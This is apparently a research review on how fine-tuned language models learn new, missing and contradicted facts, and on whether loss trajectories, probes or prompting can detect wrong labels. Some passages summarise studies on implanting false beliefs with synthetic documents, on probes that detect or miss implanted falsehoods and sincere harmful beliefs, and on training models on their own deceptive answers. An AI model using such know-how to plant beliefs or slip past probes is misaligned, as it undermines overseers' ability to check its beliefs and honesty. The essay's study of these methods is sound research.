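When a developer fine-tunes a language model on a fact, the model may already give that answer, have no answer, or firmly give a different one. Researchers have found that models learn facts they already know much faster than facts they don't. The evidence on how quickly models learn contradicted facts is weaker, because researchers have mostly measured how many of these facts a model has learned by the end of training and how well it uses them.

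### Facts the model knows and facts it doesn't

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) made the first careful measurement in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and factual questions such as where a person was born or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question using ten prompts. For each prompt they recorded the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the questions by how often the 170 answers to each were right.

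| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer right with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, but some samples right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
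| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

They fine-tuned the model for 50 epochs on 6,142 questions, all with correct labels, and varied the share of unknown ones. Accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten epochs. By then the model had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, whatever the share of unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had fitted all the examples.

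Part of this gap exists because the model could already answer the highly known questions before training. It mostly had to learn how to present the answers, which every training example teaches. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a follow-up that uses only highly known and unknown facts, treats progress on the known ones as adaptation to the task format. It also argues that facts like a state's capital are so isolated that learning one is unlikely to help with another. This matches the kernel account, in which a network learns what many examples share faster than what is peculiar to one.

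Fitting the unknown facts also damaged other knowledge. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best epoch to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Most of the damage came late in training, which is one argument for stopping early.

The "unknown" category probably contains some contradicted facts too. A question belongs there if the model never gives the right answer, whether its wrong answers vary or are always the same. For Benedict, the recorded answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, which looks like guessing. But if the model had answered "Louisiana" all 170 times, the question would have been in the same category. It would be useful to use the recorded answers to separate varied wrong answers from consistent ones, then check whether the two groups' learning speeds differ.

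Gekhman and colleagues deliberately left out false labels about real subjects. Their appendix gives the example of training a model to answer that Barack Obama was born in London. If the model already knows he was born in Honolulu, this would update existing knowledge rather than add new knowledge. They also worried that made-up facts might behave differently from real ones. Leaving them out was sensible for their purpose, but it means that the best-known result on slow fact learning did not test the Sydney case.

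### Partial knowledge and the rate of learning

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how quickly a model learned individual facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give the code for each of 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the signs and symptoms of disease. The code for ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. They trained the model for 20 epochs with LoRA, using five wordings of each question, and recorded the first epoch at which its greedy answer was right.

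Before training, they also drew 50 random answers for each term. If at least one was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of that term.

| | Latent knowledge | No latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to learn | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Peak rate of learning | 21.1% of terms per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7% of terms per epoch, at epoch 4 |
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

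The model learned terms faster when it had more latent knowledge of them. Among the terms with latent knowledge, it learned those with at least 10% of the samples right in 1.0 epoch on average, and the rest in 3.4. The means probably understate the difference between the two columns, because the model had still not learned roughly 30% of the terms in the right-hand column when training stopped. However, the percentages imply that the left-hand column contains only about 60 of the 800 terms.

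Terms with latent knowledge might be more common in medical writing, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how common each term was with a Cox model, a regression for the time until an event. After the adjustment, the model was still about 2.6 times as likely to learn a term in a given epoch if it had latent knowledge of it (the results table gives 2.72). This figure is an average, because the ratio changed during training.

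We can also express latent knowledge as a starting loss. The random samples follow the model's probabilities, so a code that appears once in 50 samples has a probability of roughly 2%, or a loss of 3.9, and one that appears in 10% of samples has a loss of 2.3. The study therefore shows, more or less, that the model learns a label sooner if the label's starting loss is lower. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi suggest that latent knowledge narrows the model's search to a few plausible codes, though they call this somewhat speculative.

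The study tested for missing knowledge, not for contradiction. As in the PaLM experiment, the group without latent knowledge could include both terms for which the model guessed among many codes and terms for which it firmly gave one wrong code. The mean of 11.4 epochs doesn't show whether the model learned one kind more slowly than the other.

### Replacing an old fact

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) compared teaching models new facts with replacing old ones, using the commercial fine-tuning services for three OpenAI models and two Google models. The new facts came from recent news and profiles of invented people. The replacements were revised medical guidelines and invented new names for functions and classes in scikit-learn, a popular programming library. When the test questions differed from the training questions, the models averaged 37% accuracy on new facts and 19% on replacements.

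This may not show that contradicted facts are harder to learn, because the replacements also had harder tests. The 37% is the average for reworded versions of the training questions, whereas the models had to write code or advise on a described patient to show that they had learned a replacement. Fine-tuning barely helped when Wu and colleagues asked harder questions about the invented people, such as which of two was heavier.

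The models had much less trouble reproducing the replacements. The OpenAI models memorised 94% to 100% of the renamed code, about the same as for new facts (91% to 100%). The renamed code is the clearest case of conflict in the study, because Wu and colleagues kept only items whose real name the model had already given correctly. Two of the OpenAI models memorised just 60% and 72% of the medical updates, but those items were included if the model didn't know the new answer, whether or not it knew the old one.

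The limited evidence on speed does not suggest that replacements were learned more slowly than new facts. Wu and colleagues trained for up to 30 epochs on new facts but only up to 20 on replacements, because performance on the replacements levelled off sooner. Performance can level off before a model has learned everything, as the medical results show. Still, the code result fits the earlier argument that models learn a contradictory label slowly mainly when other training examples keep supporting the old answer, since this training set contained no examples with the old function names.

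The models could learn the label without replacing the old belief. On the coding questions, the OpenAI models used the new name correctly only 6% to 18% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o learned to answer that the function `chi2` was now called `chi_squared`, but when asked to write code with it, the model imported `chi2_stat`, which was neither the old name nor the new one. So a model may not use a new claim elsewhere even when its loss on the contradictory label is almost zero.

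*In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) compares missing and contradicted knowledge more directly. Models first learned 2,000 facts and then another 1,000, which either conflicted with their existing knowledge or did not. The models could often learn the non-conflicting facts without losing what they knew. With conflicting facts, they were much worse at both learning the new material and retaining the old, across all the model sizes and training methods in the study. This is better evidence of a difference than the commercial test provides, but it measures how much the models learned and retained, not how many steps they needed.

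A model can also forget facts that its training data doesn't contradict. In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi followed 43 gene terms whose codes the model knew before fine-tuning. The model got 24 of them wrong at some point during training, and the risk was about ten times lower for terms in the training set. If a dataset contains a false label and never repeats the true answer, the model's belief in the true answer may also weaken during training. This is an inference from the gene results, because none of those labels was false.

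### Examples that stay unlearned

Conflict might also stop a model from learning a label at all. To test this, Xue and colleagues turned each training example into a multiple-choice question and asked the fine-tuned model each question five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model got it wrong every time. On average, 15.3% of examples were unlearned.

This is hard to reconcile with the PaLM experiment, where the model eventually fitted every example. One reason may be that Gekhman and colleagues tested the model on the questions it had trained on, while Xue and colleagues changed the format. A model could reproduce a sentence from training and still choose the wrong option. Training time also differed, but doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Xue and colleagues increased training on medical questions from two epochs to ten, the model's coverage of its knowledge gaps rose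 only from 65.3% to 66.8%.

They attribute the unlearned examples to five causes, including conflict with pretraining (13.2%) and missing knowledge (18.7%). The five shares add up to only 78%, and the figure for conflict is hard to interpret because the paper defines conflict in two ways. The main method counts an example as a conflict if the model was confident in a different answer before fine-tuning. The breakdown by cause instead counts it if the model's predictions changed a lot during fine-tuning (a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.3). This second criterion could miss the clearest conflicts, since a model that kept its old answer would hardly change its predictions.

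The stronger evidence that conflict blocks learning comes from Xue and colleagues' attempt to correct the models with further pretraining. Across four models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, and the share of conflicting examples fell by 2.5 to 4.0 points. We would expect this if conflict had been hindering learning. But the evidence is indirect, because the further pretraining could also have filled gaps in the models' knowledge.

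When Xue and colleagues applied the treatment to OLMo2, a model with a public pretraining corpus, its performance fell on all six general benchmarks, by 1.2% to 8.1%. They suggest that the model was still adjusting to the new information, but did not show that its performance later recovered.

Xue and colleagues always treat the label as correct, but some of their examples make that doubtful. One concerns the best route to a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists haven't settled. The model favours string theory, and the label is loop quantum gravity.

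### False facts of different plausibility

Slocum and colleagues knew that the facts they were teaching were false. They implanted 24 of them, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They sorted the facts into four grades:

- **After the knowledge cutoff:** Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. The model has read nothing that contradicts this.
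- **Before the cutoff:** the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022. This contradicts the news but no basic knowledge.
- **Subtle:** Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Egregious:** gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

The models generally learned the plausible facts well enough to use them in other tasks and to defend them when another model argued against them. They held to the egregious ones less consistently, as with the model that used the inverse-cube law in calculations but rejected it in a text. In a separate test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to detect implanted falsehoods. The probes missed all the falsehoods from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it, but detected most of the less plausible ones.

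The grades don't cleanly separate missing knowledge from contradicted knowledge. For the period after the cutoff, Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, and the false version was often that the event hadn't happened. The untrained model already tended to find that version more likely, so these false facts were closer to agreeing with its beliefs than to filling a gap in its knowledge.

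In their appendix on plausibility, the probability the model gave to the false answer before training predicted how well training instilled the fact. The r² was about 0.6 on most tests, meaning that the starting probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were weaker predictors. The appendix does not report how fast the model learned each fact.

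In another appendix, which comes closer to measuring speed, Slocum and colleagues trained separate models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief in the false facts typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, and the egregious facts needed more. For egregious facts, repeating the same documents also worked less well than training on more varied ones. With the number of training steps fixed, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief in one such fact from 80% to 50%.

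This is reasonable evidence that a model needs more training to accept a claim that conflicts with more of what it knows, but it doesn't show that the loss falls more slowly. A model can learn to predict documents about inverse-cube gravity long before it will rely on the law, just as GPT-4o learned a function's new name without using it. A developer watching only the loss might see fast learning when Slocum and colleagues would still find that the model didn't believe the claim.

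### Missing or contradicted?

A contradicted label and an unknown one can start with the same loss, but only the contradicted one has a confident rival.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how models learn facts when they have no competing belief. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on biographies of invented people. The models quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was, but not which belonged to whom. Their loss then stayed flat for a period almost proportional to the number of people, before they began to learn individual facts. During this period, the loss equalled the entropy of the distribution of answers, which is the loss expected from a model that has learned only how common each answer is.

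The same comparison can be made for a single question. If a model is guessing, its loss on a plausible label should be close to the entropy of its own prediction. If the loss is far above the entropy, the model was confident in a different answer. Suppose a model gives the label a probability of 2% in two cases. In the first, it gives 96% to one other town and spreads the remaining 2% over 48 more. In the second, it gives 2% to each of 50 towns, including the label. The loss is the same in both cases, but it is far above the entropy only in the first.

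| | Contradicted | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting loss on the label | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.27 | 3.9 |
| Steps until the label reaches 50%, trained alone | about 26 | about 48 |

The last row assumes that each step changes the scores directly by 0.1 times the label minus the prediction. Under this assumption, the model learns the *contradicted* label almost twice as fast as it learns a label when knowledge is missing, because each step raises the label's score and lowers the score of the only other likely answer. When knowledge is missing, the decrease is spread over 49 towns.

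The order can reverse if other training examples keep supporting the old answer, as with the two phrasings of the question about Australia. Real models are far more complicated, but the calculation shows why there may be no general rule about whether models learn contradicted facts more slowly than missing ones.

A developer can check for a confident rival answer before training starts, so it is unclear whether learning speed adds anything. Testing how speed itself behaves would require comparing known, unknown and contradicted facts in a single training run. The questions should have the same form and draw on the same pool of answers. The contradicted and unknown facts should start with the same loss, and the experimenters should vary how many other examples support the old answers. They would then record the loss on every label throughout training.

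Some of the contradictory labels should also be true. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) already has part of the necessary design. It uses 12 recent events for which the base model strongly prefers the true outcome. For each event, it creates one training set with the true outcome and two with the same false one. It studies whether training a model against its beliefs causes misalignment, but the losses from such runs could also show how much a contradiction slows learning when the subject stays the same. A matched set of events that the model knows nothing about would add the missing case of unknown facts.

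## Learning speed compared with asking or probing the model first

A developer who doubts the label "Sydney" can ask the model for the capital of Australia before training. If the model answers "Canberra" with 98% probability, that one question is enough to show the conflict. Learning speed helps detect conflict only if it reveals something that the model's answers before training do not.

Learning speed may reveal little about beliefs that the model already expresses when asked. The loss trajectory could still show how strongly other knowledge or other labels support an answer. It might also reveal knowledge that the model represents internally but does not use when it answers.

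### How much the starting loss already contains

Most of the statistics in the earlier sections are averages over training, so they partly measure the starting loss. In the hundred-example model with all predictions starting at 0.8, they measure only the starting loss, because every error shrinks by the same percentage at each step. Ranking the examples by learning time or average error therefore gives the same ranking as sorting them by loss before training.

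Learning speed adds information only when a model learns labels with the same starting loss at different speeds. This can happen within one model, where a flipped label took about a hundred times as long to learn alongside the other 99 examples as it did alone. So when starting loss is equal, slow learning may reflect the rest of the training set more than the model's prior belief.

That is still useful for finding wrong labels, but it may not require training either. A developer can use a pretrained model's internal representations to find the examples closest to the suspicious one, then check whether they have the same label. *LEMoN* (2024) includes methods of this kind in its comparison of error detectors for images. It reports that the representations of CLIP, the image and text model, worked better than the answers CLIP gave without any training on the task.

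### A fair comparison

To find out whether speed adds anything, an experimenter could do the following:

1. Before training, record the probability of every answer to each question, averaged over several wordings.
2. Pair each wrong label with a correct label that has the same starting loss and whose question has the same entropy.
3. Train on the whole dataset and record the loss on every label.
4. Count how often the wrong label in a pair is the slower one. If it is slower in only half of the pairs, speed has added nothing.

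When the shared starting loss is high and the entropy is low, both labels in a pair contradict a confident answer, with the wrong label contradicting a true belief and the correct label contradicting a false one. If the model reliably learned the wrong label more slowly, learning speed would be evidence of which label is true, not only of conflict. This could happen if true answers fit better with the model's other knowledge, but it's far from guaranteed.

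With a large dataset, the experimenter can skip matching and instead train one error detector on the starting probabilities and another on those probabilities plus the trajectory, then compare them on new examples. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) already separates some of this information by computing each image's average loss over the first few epochs, before the main drop in the loss, and after that drop. Removing the later averages would show how much they contribute, although even the early ones reflect some training.

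A fair comparison should also correct the model's starting answers for bias. Suppose an idealised version of the model that answered YES to every logic question has log-odds for YES, ln(p / (1 − p)), of 5 for valid conclusions and 1 for invalid ones. Subtracting 3 from both removes the bias, leaving 2 and −2, so the corrected answers are YES for valid conclusions and NO for invalid ones.

| Conclusion | Given label | Label correct? | Starting loss | Loss after removing the bias |
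|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | YES | Yes | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Invalid | NO | Yes | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Invalid | YES | No | 0.31 | 2.13 |
| Valid | NO | No | 5.01 | 2.13 |

The model's bias toward YES gives a correct NO a higher starting loss than an incorrect YES. Correcting for this bias by subtracting one number makes the loss separate right labels from wrong ones perfectly. Training would probably remove the bias early, since nearly every example helps to correct it, and the loss on the invalid conclusion labelled YES would rise from 0.31 to 2.13. A trajectory method would seem to have detected the wrong label from this rise, but the subtraction reveals the same thing before training.

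Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, found that calibrating the model that scores the labels made error detection more accurate and more robust. If a learning trajectory beats only an uncalibrated starting loss, that is weak evidence that tracking learning speed helps.

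### What researchers have compared

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, showed that a single loss value per example can be quite effective for finding wrong labels. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, on datasets with wrong labels, then used its loss to rank examples it had not trained on. In one dataset of tweets tagged for parts of speech, 5% of the labels were wrong. To make the errors realistic, Chong and colleagues used labels that dissenting annotators had given.

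The loss ranking had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.66, compared with 0.30 for an older classifier built on word vectors and about 0.05 for a random ranking. Checking as many top-ranked labels as there were errors found 65% of the errors, and checking twice as many found 88%. On pairs of sentences with a similar share of errors, the loss ranking scored 0.54 and the older classifier 0.20. The advantage was smallest, 0.48 against 0.41, on a set of tweets where most annotators had chosen the wrong label.

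Processing the probabilities in more elaborate ways hardly helped. Confident learning reweights them using estimates of how often annotators confuse each pair of classes. Adding it to a group of three pretrained models left the score for the tweets at 0.68 and raised the score for the sentence pairs from 0.61 to 0.62. The quality of the model mattered much more, and across 13 pretrained models, those with a lower loss on the task were consistently better at finding errors.

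These results don't settle the question, because Chong and colleagues did not compare their ranking with any trajectory method. Their loss also comes from a model that has already trained on other labels. DeBERTa needs a new output layer for such a task, so it has no meaningful answer until it has trained on some labels. The loss on unseen examples therefore reflects what the model learned from both pretraining and the other labels. This makes it a strong rival to learning speed, because it can reveal contradictions within the dataset without letting the model memorise the label being checked.

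Larger language models can label the examples themselves. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to find errors in existing datasets and estimated that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. When a model was more than 95% confident in a different label, the given label was a human error more than two-thirds of the time. This supports asking the model first, but in up to a third of these high-confidence disagreements, the given label was not an error.

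*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. Four annotators judged 500 pairs of sentences for implication or contradiction and explained every label they chose. At least a month later, they reviewed the explanations. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had given it rejected all of their own explanations for it. About 15% of the 878 labels were errors by this standard.

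The table gives the average precision of several rankings and the percentage of errors among the 100 labels each one found most suspicious.

| Ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.7% | 15% |
| Similarity to loss trajectories of known errors | 17.7% | 18% |
| Average confidence over the epochs | 22.8% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5's rating of the explanations | 17.6% | 21% |
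| GPT-4's rating of the explanations | 31.3% | 46% |
| Number of annotators who chose the label | 40.8% | 42% |

Asking GPT-4 worked much better than watching a model learn, but the comparison favored GPT-4. The training trajectories came from DistilRoBERTa, a far smaller model, and only the GPT models saw the explanations. GPT-3.5 saw the same explanations and still did worse than the average-confidence measure, so much of GPT-4's advantage probably comes from being a better model.

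Weber-Genzel and colleagues also found that GPT-4's scores correlated little or not at all with those from the trajectories. When they used each score to break ties between labels that the same number of annotators had chosen, average confidence reached an average precision of 50.4% and GPT-4 47.4%. The trajectories therefore contained some information that GPT-4's ratings lacked. The experiment did not test whether DistilRoBERTa could have provided the same information without a trajectory.

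Training trajectories seem most likely to add information on subjects that pretraining barely covered. Li and colleagues make this argument for medical images, where a general model may know too little to judge a label. In their data, the entropy of the model's predictions was similar for correct and wrong labels early in training and separated only later. However, entropy does not depend on the given label, so two examples with the same entropy can have very different losses. The early overlap therefore does not show that the starting loss would have missed the wrong labels.

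None of these studies held the starting loss fixed, so the central comparison has not yet been made. Asking the model first also takes less compute. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) points out that trajectory methods need a complete training run for each task. A developer who was going to train the model anyway can record the losses with little extra compute, but by the time they are available, the model has already trained on the bad labels.

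### Knowledge that the model does not express

The starting loss cannot reveal a conflict with knowledge that the model represents but does not use in its answers.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a clear example in simple statements with the word "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. Laubrock gave 748 pairs of true and false negated statements to six base models, which are pretrained but not trained further as assistants, and asked whether each statement was true or false. Laubrock also trained probes on the models' activations at the last position of the prompt, where the answer is formed, and tested the probes on statements that were not in their training data.

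The probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six models, but the models' answers did so only for Qwen3 and OLMo 3. OLMo 2's answers had an AUC of only about 0.71, and Apertus, at about 0.27, tended to rate false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. (These AUCs are converted from the sensitivity measure in the paper.) The two Gemma models' answers also did worse than their probes, but these results are uncertain because the models put so little probability on the words "True" and "False".

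OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, a bias that resembles the shifted threshold of the YES-saying model. Correcting for it by moving the threshold wouldn't change the order of the statements, so it couldn't improve an AUC of 0.27. Even with that correction, Apertus's starting loss would do worse than chance on this task, because it would tend to flag the correct labels. After supervised fine-tuning by their developers, both models ranked the statements almost perfectly, and the probes were perfect throughout.

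In a second experiment, which looked directly at false training data, researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the gender of blog authors from their writing and kept 34 persuasive responses that reached the wrong conclusion. A probe of the model's activations just before it began to reason recovered the true gender in 25 of the 34 cases (74%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 85%).

The responses were not necessarily cases of hidden knowledge. The researchers sampled 16 answers for each blog post and picked out persuasive wrong ones, so the model may have given the right answer in many of the others. They fine-tuned the model on the false responses to see whether it would become dishonest on other tasks, and found only weak effects. They did not measure learning speed. Since the model had written the responses itself, their loss was probably low from the start, and a developer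 looking for high-loss labels would have had little reason to suspect them.

### Would a model learn such labels slowly?

By the simplest argument, a model that already gives the false answer should learn the false label quickly. Its p − y is close to zero, so there is almost nothing to learn, whatever the activations contain.

The argument that a model learns a false label slowly depends on the other labels. If most of them are true, the model can fit the true ones all at once by connecting its output to information it already represents. As its answers become more accurate, they start to contradict the false label, so the loss on that label should rise before it falls.

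The hundred-example model can represent this with one change. Suppose the examples are statements, and let hᵢ be +1 if the model internally represents statement i as true and −1 if it represents it as false. These representations are all correct, but the output ignores them, so every prediction starts at 0. Ninety labels agree with h and ten do not. Let the kernel be

K = hhᵀ + 0.01·I.

Multiplying every label and prediction by its hᵢ turns this into the original model, with the same solution. All hundred labels start with an error of 1, so we cannot identify any of the wrong ones from the starting loss. After five steps, the errors on the wrong and correct labels have diverged as before, and the loss separates the two groups perfectly.

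The model's prediction takes about 25,600 steps to move halfway to a wrong label in this group, but about 137 steps when the model trains on that label alone. So whether hidden knowledge slows learning depends on whether using that knowledge helps the model fit the rest of the training set.

Laubrock provides evidence that training can connect the output to existing representations in this way. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a news text. Before fine-tuning, probes could already detect the authorship of separate newspaper articles from the model's activations, but the model's output had an AUC of 0.46 on those articles. After fine-tuning, the AUC was about 0.94 with correct labels on the judgments and 0.48 with random labels.

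The trained model's mistakes also suggest that training on correct labels made its output follow information that was already there. On short chat messages, its answers became worse than chance, with an AUC of about 0.34, because some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. The answers followed the scores of a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news texts in the untrained model, with a rank correlation of 0.68. With random labels, the correlation was 0.04.

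This supports the step that slow learning depends on, but Laubrock did not mix a few false labels into the correct ones or track the loss on individual labels. The signal may also be weak even when a probe is perfect. If the representation contributes only a hundredth as much to the activations, the kernel becomes 0.0001·hhᵀ + 0.01·I. The shared pattern then has an eigenvalue of 0.02, compared with 0.01 for memorising a single example. The true labels have almost no advantage in learning speed, although a probe can still read h perfectly by giving it a larger weight.

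A rising loss would not prove that the model had the knowledge before training, because the loss also rises when a model learns the contrary answer during the same run. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to probe the model before training or compare it with a similar model that lacks the representation.

### The limits of probes and elicitation

Probes also need labels, which is a problem when the supervisors are untrusted. Laubrock's probes had correct labels. If a developer has only the suspect dataset, a probe trained on it should tolerate a small share of random errors, as long as it never trains on the example it is used to check. But if the errors follow a rule, the probe may learn that rule instead of the truth.

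Training the probe on a simpler task with reliable labels does not always help. When Laubrock trained probes on plain statements about cities and applied them to negated ones, the probes for the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models usually ranked false statements above true ones, with AUCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. These probes had apparently learned whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not".

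Unsupervised elicitation is meant to work without labels. One method searches a model's activations for a direction that gives confident, opposite scores to "Yes" and "No" answers to the same question. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several unsupervised methods, along with probes trained on easy labelled questions, under conditions that might occur in a real dataset.

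Many of the methods failed when another feature was more prominent than truth. When used to judge whether political statements were accurate, almost all of them tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than accuracy. On mathematics problems, most lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two solutions.

When at least 99% of the command sequences in the training set were safe, no method that relied on that set had an AUC above 0.75 for telling safe commands from malicious ones. A probe trained instead on easy number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Label checking may involve similarly unbalanced data, because a good dataset may contain one false answer in a hundred. Learning speed could have an advantage here, since a large majority of true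 labels should make the false ones stand out. Canavan and colleagues did not test any method based on fine-tuning, so this advantage remains theoretical.

They also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. All the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics, even though some ranked the mathematical solutions well. A developer who took confident disagreement as a sign of a wrong label would therefore flag many labels on questions that have no correct answer.

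No method can find a conflict if the model sincerely accepts the false claim. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) reports that probes found little sign of conflict in a model trained towards believing that its harmful behaviour was right. However, one of the probes also flagged the unmodified model in 33% to 83% of cases, depending on the layer.

A model may come to accept a falsehood simply because it is common. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on invented facts where the "true" answer about a subject was the most frequent one. The networks memorised the facts within a few steps and only later developed an internal direction that separated true statements from false ones. This direction helped them predict text in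 which false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues found such clustering in real news, where two events in the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

If large models learn truth in a similar way, they may repeat a popular misconception in their answers, and a probe may also classify it as true.

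## Supervisor mistakes that follow a pattern

If an annotator enters the largest city as the capital of every country, a single rule produces all the wrong labels. A gradient step on "Sydney" for Australia then makes the model more likely to answer with the largest city for other countries, which lowers the loss on "Toronto" for Canada. Training on other examples does not lower the loss on an isolated false label in this way.

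### Ten wrong labels that share a feature

One extra term in the hundred-example model shows how large the difference can be. Ninety similar photographs still have the label +1 and ten have −1, the loss is squared, and all predictions start at 0. But suppose the ten wrong labels all fall on photographs with a watermark, which the other ninety lack. Let f be a column with a 1 for each watermarked photograph and a 0 for every other. The kernel is now

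K = 11ᵀ + ffᵀ + 0.01·I.

The list of labels equals 1 − 2f, so the model can fit it with just two patterns, the one that all the photographs share and the one that the watermarked photographs share. Combinations of these two patterns have the eigenvalues 101.11 and 8.91. The other 98 eigenvalues are still 0.01, but they no longer matter, because no part of the labels lies along them. In continuous time the predictions are

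- correct examples: 1 − 0.77e^(−101.11t) − 0.23e^(−8.91t)
- flipped examples: −1 − 0.86e^(−101.11t) + 1.86e^(−8.91t)

The model now learns the wrong labels at a rate of 8.91 instead of 0.01, about 900 times as fast. With a step size of 0.005, the predictions for the flipped examples rise to 0.52 in three steps, then fall below zero at step 14. Without the watermark, they took about 11,800 steps to fall below zero.

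A firm prior belief makes almost no difference to how fast the model learns the flipped labels. Even if pretraining has already brought every prediction to 0.8 or 1, the predictions for the flipped examples drop below zero after 13 steps. A single flipped label took 116 steps from 0.8 when the model trained on nothing else. The model learns the ten watermarked labels faster, despite ninety opposing examples, because each step combines ten updates to the same feature. Even a faint watermark speeds up learning. If it contributes only 0.01 to the kernel instead of 1, no more than the features unique to each photograph, the model still fits the wrong labels ten times as fast as it would without the watermark.

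Real rules have exceptions. Suppose twenty photographs have the watermark and fifteen of them have wrong labels. The model first moves all twenty predictions towards −0.5, the average of their labels. The fifteen wrong labels are on the right side of zero after 12 steps, while the five *correct* ones take about 8,100. Anyone who flagged the slowest labels in this group would flag exactly the wrong ones. With five wrong labels out of twenty, the result is reversed and the wrong labels are the slow ones again. **Within a group of examples that the model treats alike, the slow labels are the ones in the minority, whether they are true or false.**

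### Students that absorb their supervisor's errors

Most experiments on learnable mistakes use weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable model (the supervisor) supplies the labels for a more capable one (the student). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. These models are now old, but the experiments remain the most detailed account of how a student learns to reproduce its supervisor's errors.

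They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, let it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on the results. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student recovers half the gap. A student that only imitates its supervisor recovers none of it.

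Nearly all the students outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the recovered share ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10%.

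On the reward-modelling task, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. No example repeats within an epoch, so the fall can't come from memorising individual labels. The students must have learned something general about where their supervisors go wrong. When Burns and colleagues stopped each run at its best point, which they could find only with the true labels, the students recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on reward modelling and 15 more on the language tasks.

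A detector based on learning speed depends on this order, in which the model learns the task first and the supervisor's errors later. But the time between the two can be short, and Burns and colleagues tracked average accuracy and agreement rather than the loss on individual labels.

The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they were copying some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, although they trained on the same labels and had more capacity to fit the mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones. But part of the trend arises simply because larger models are wrong less often, whatever labels they train on. On a yes-or-no question that the supervisor gets wrong, any wrong answer agrees with the supervisor.

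### Six kinds of error at the same accuracy

Two supervisors with equal accuracy can have very different effects on a student. Burns and colleagues showed this first with linear classifiers on top of a model's internal features, using science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly and ended up hardly more accurate. When they instead flipped labels at random until they had the same accuracy, the student did much better than its labels. They also added random flips to the answers of a supervisor with 300 features. The student filtered out the flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, so its accuracy was roughly what the supervisor's had been before the flips.

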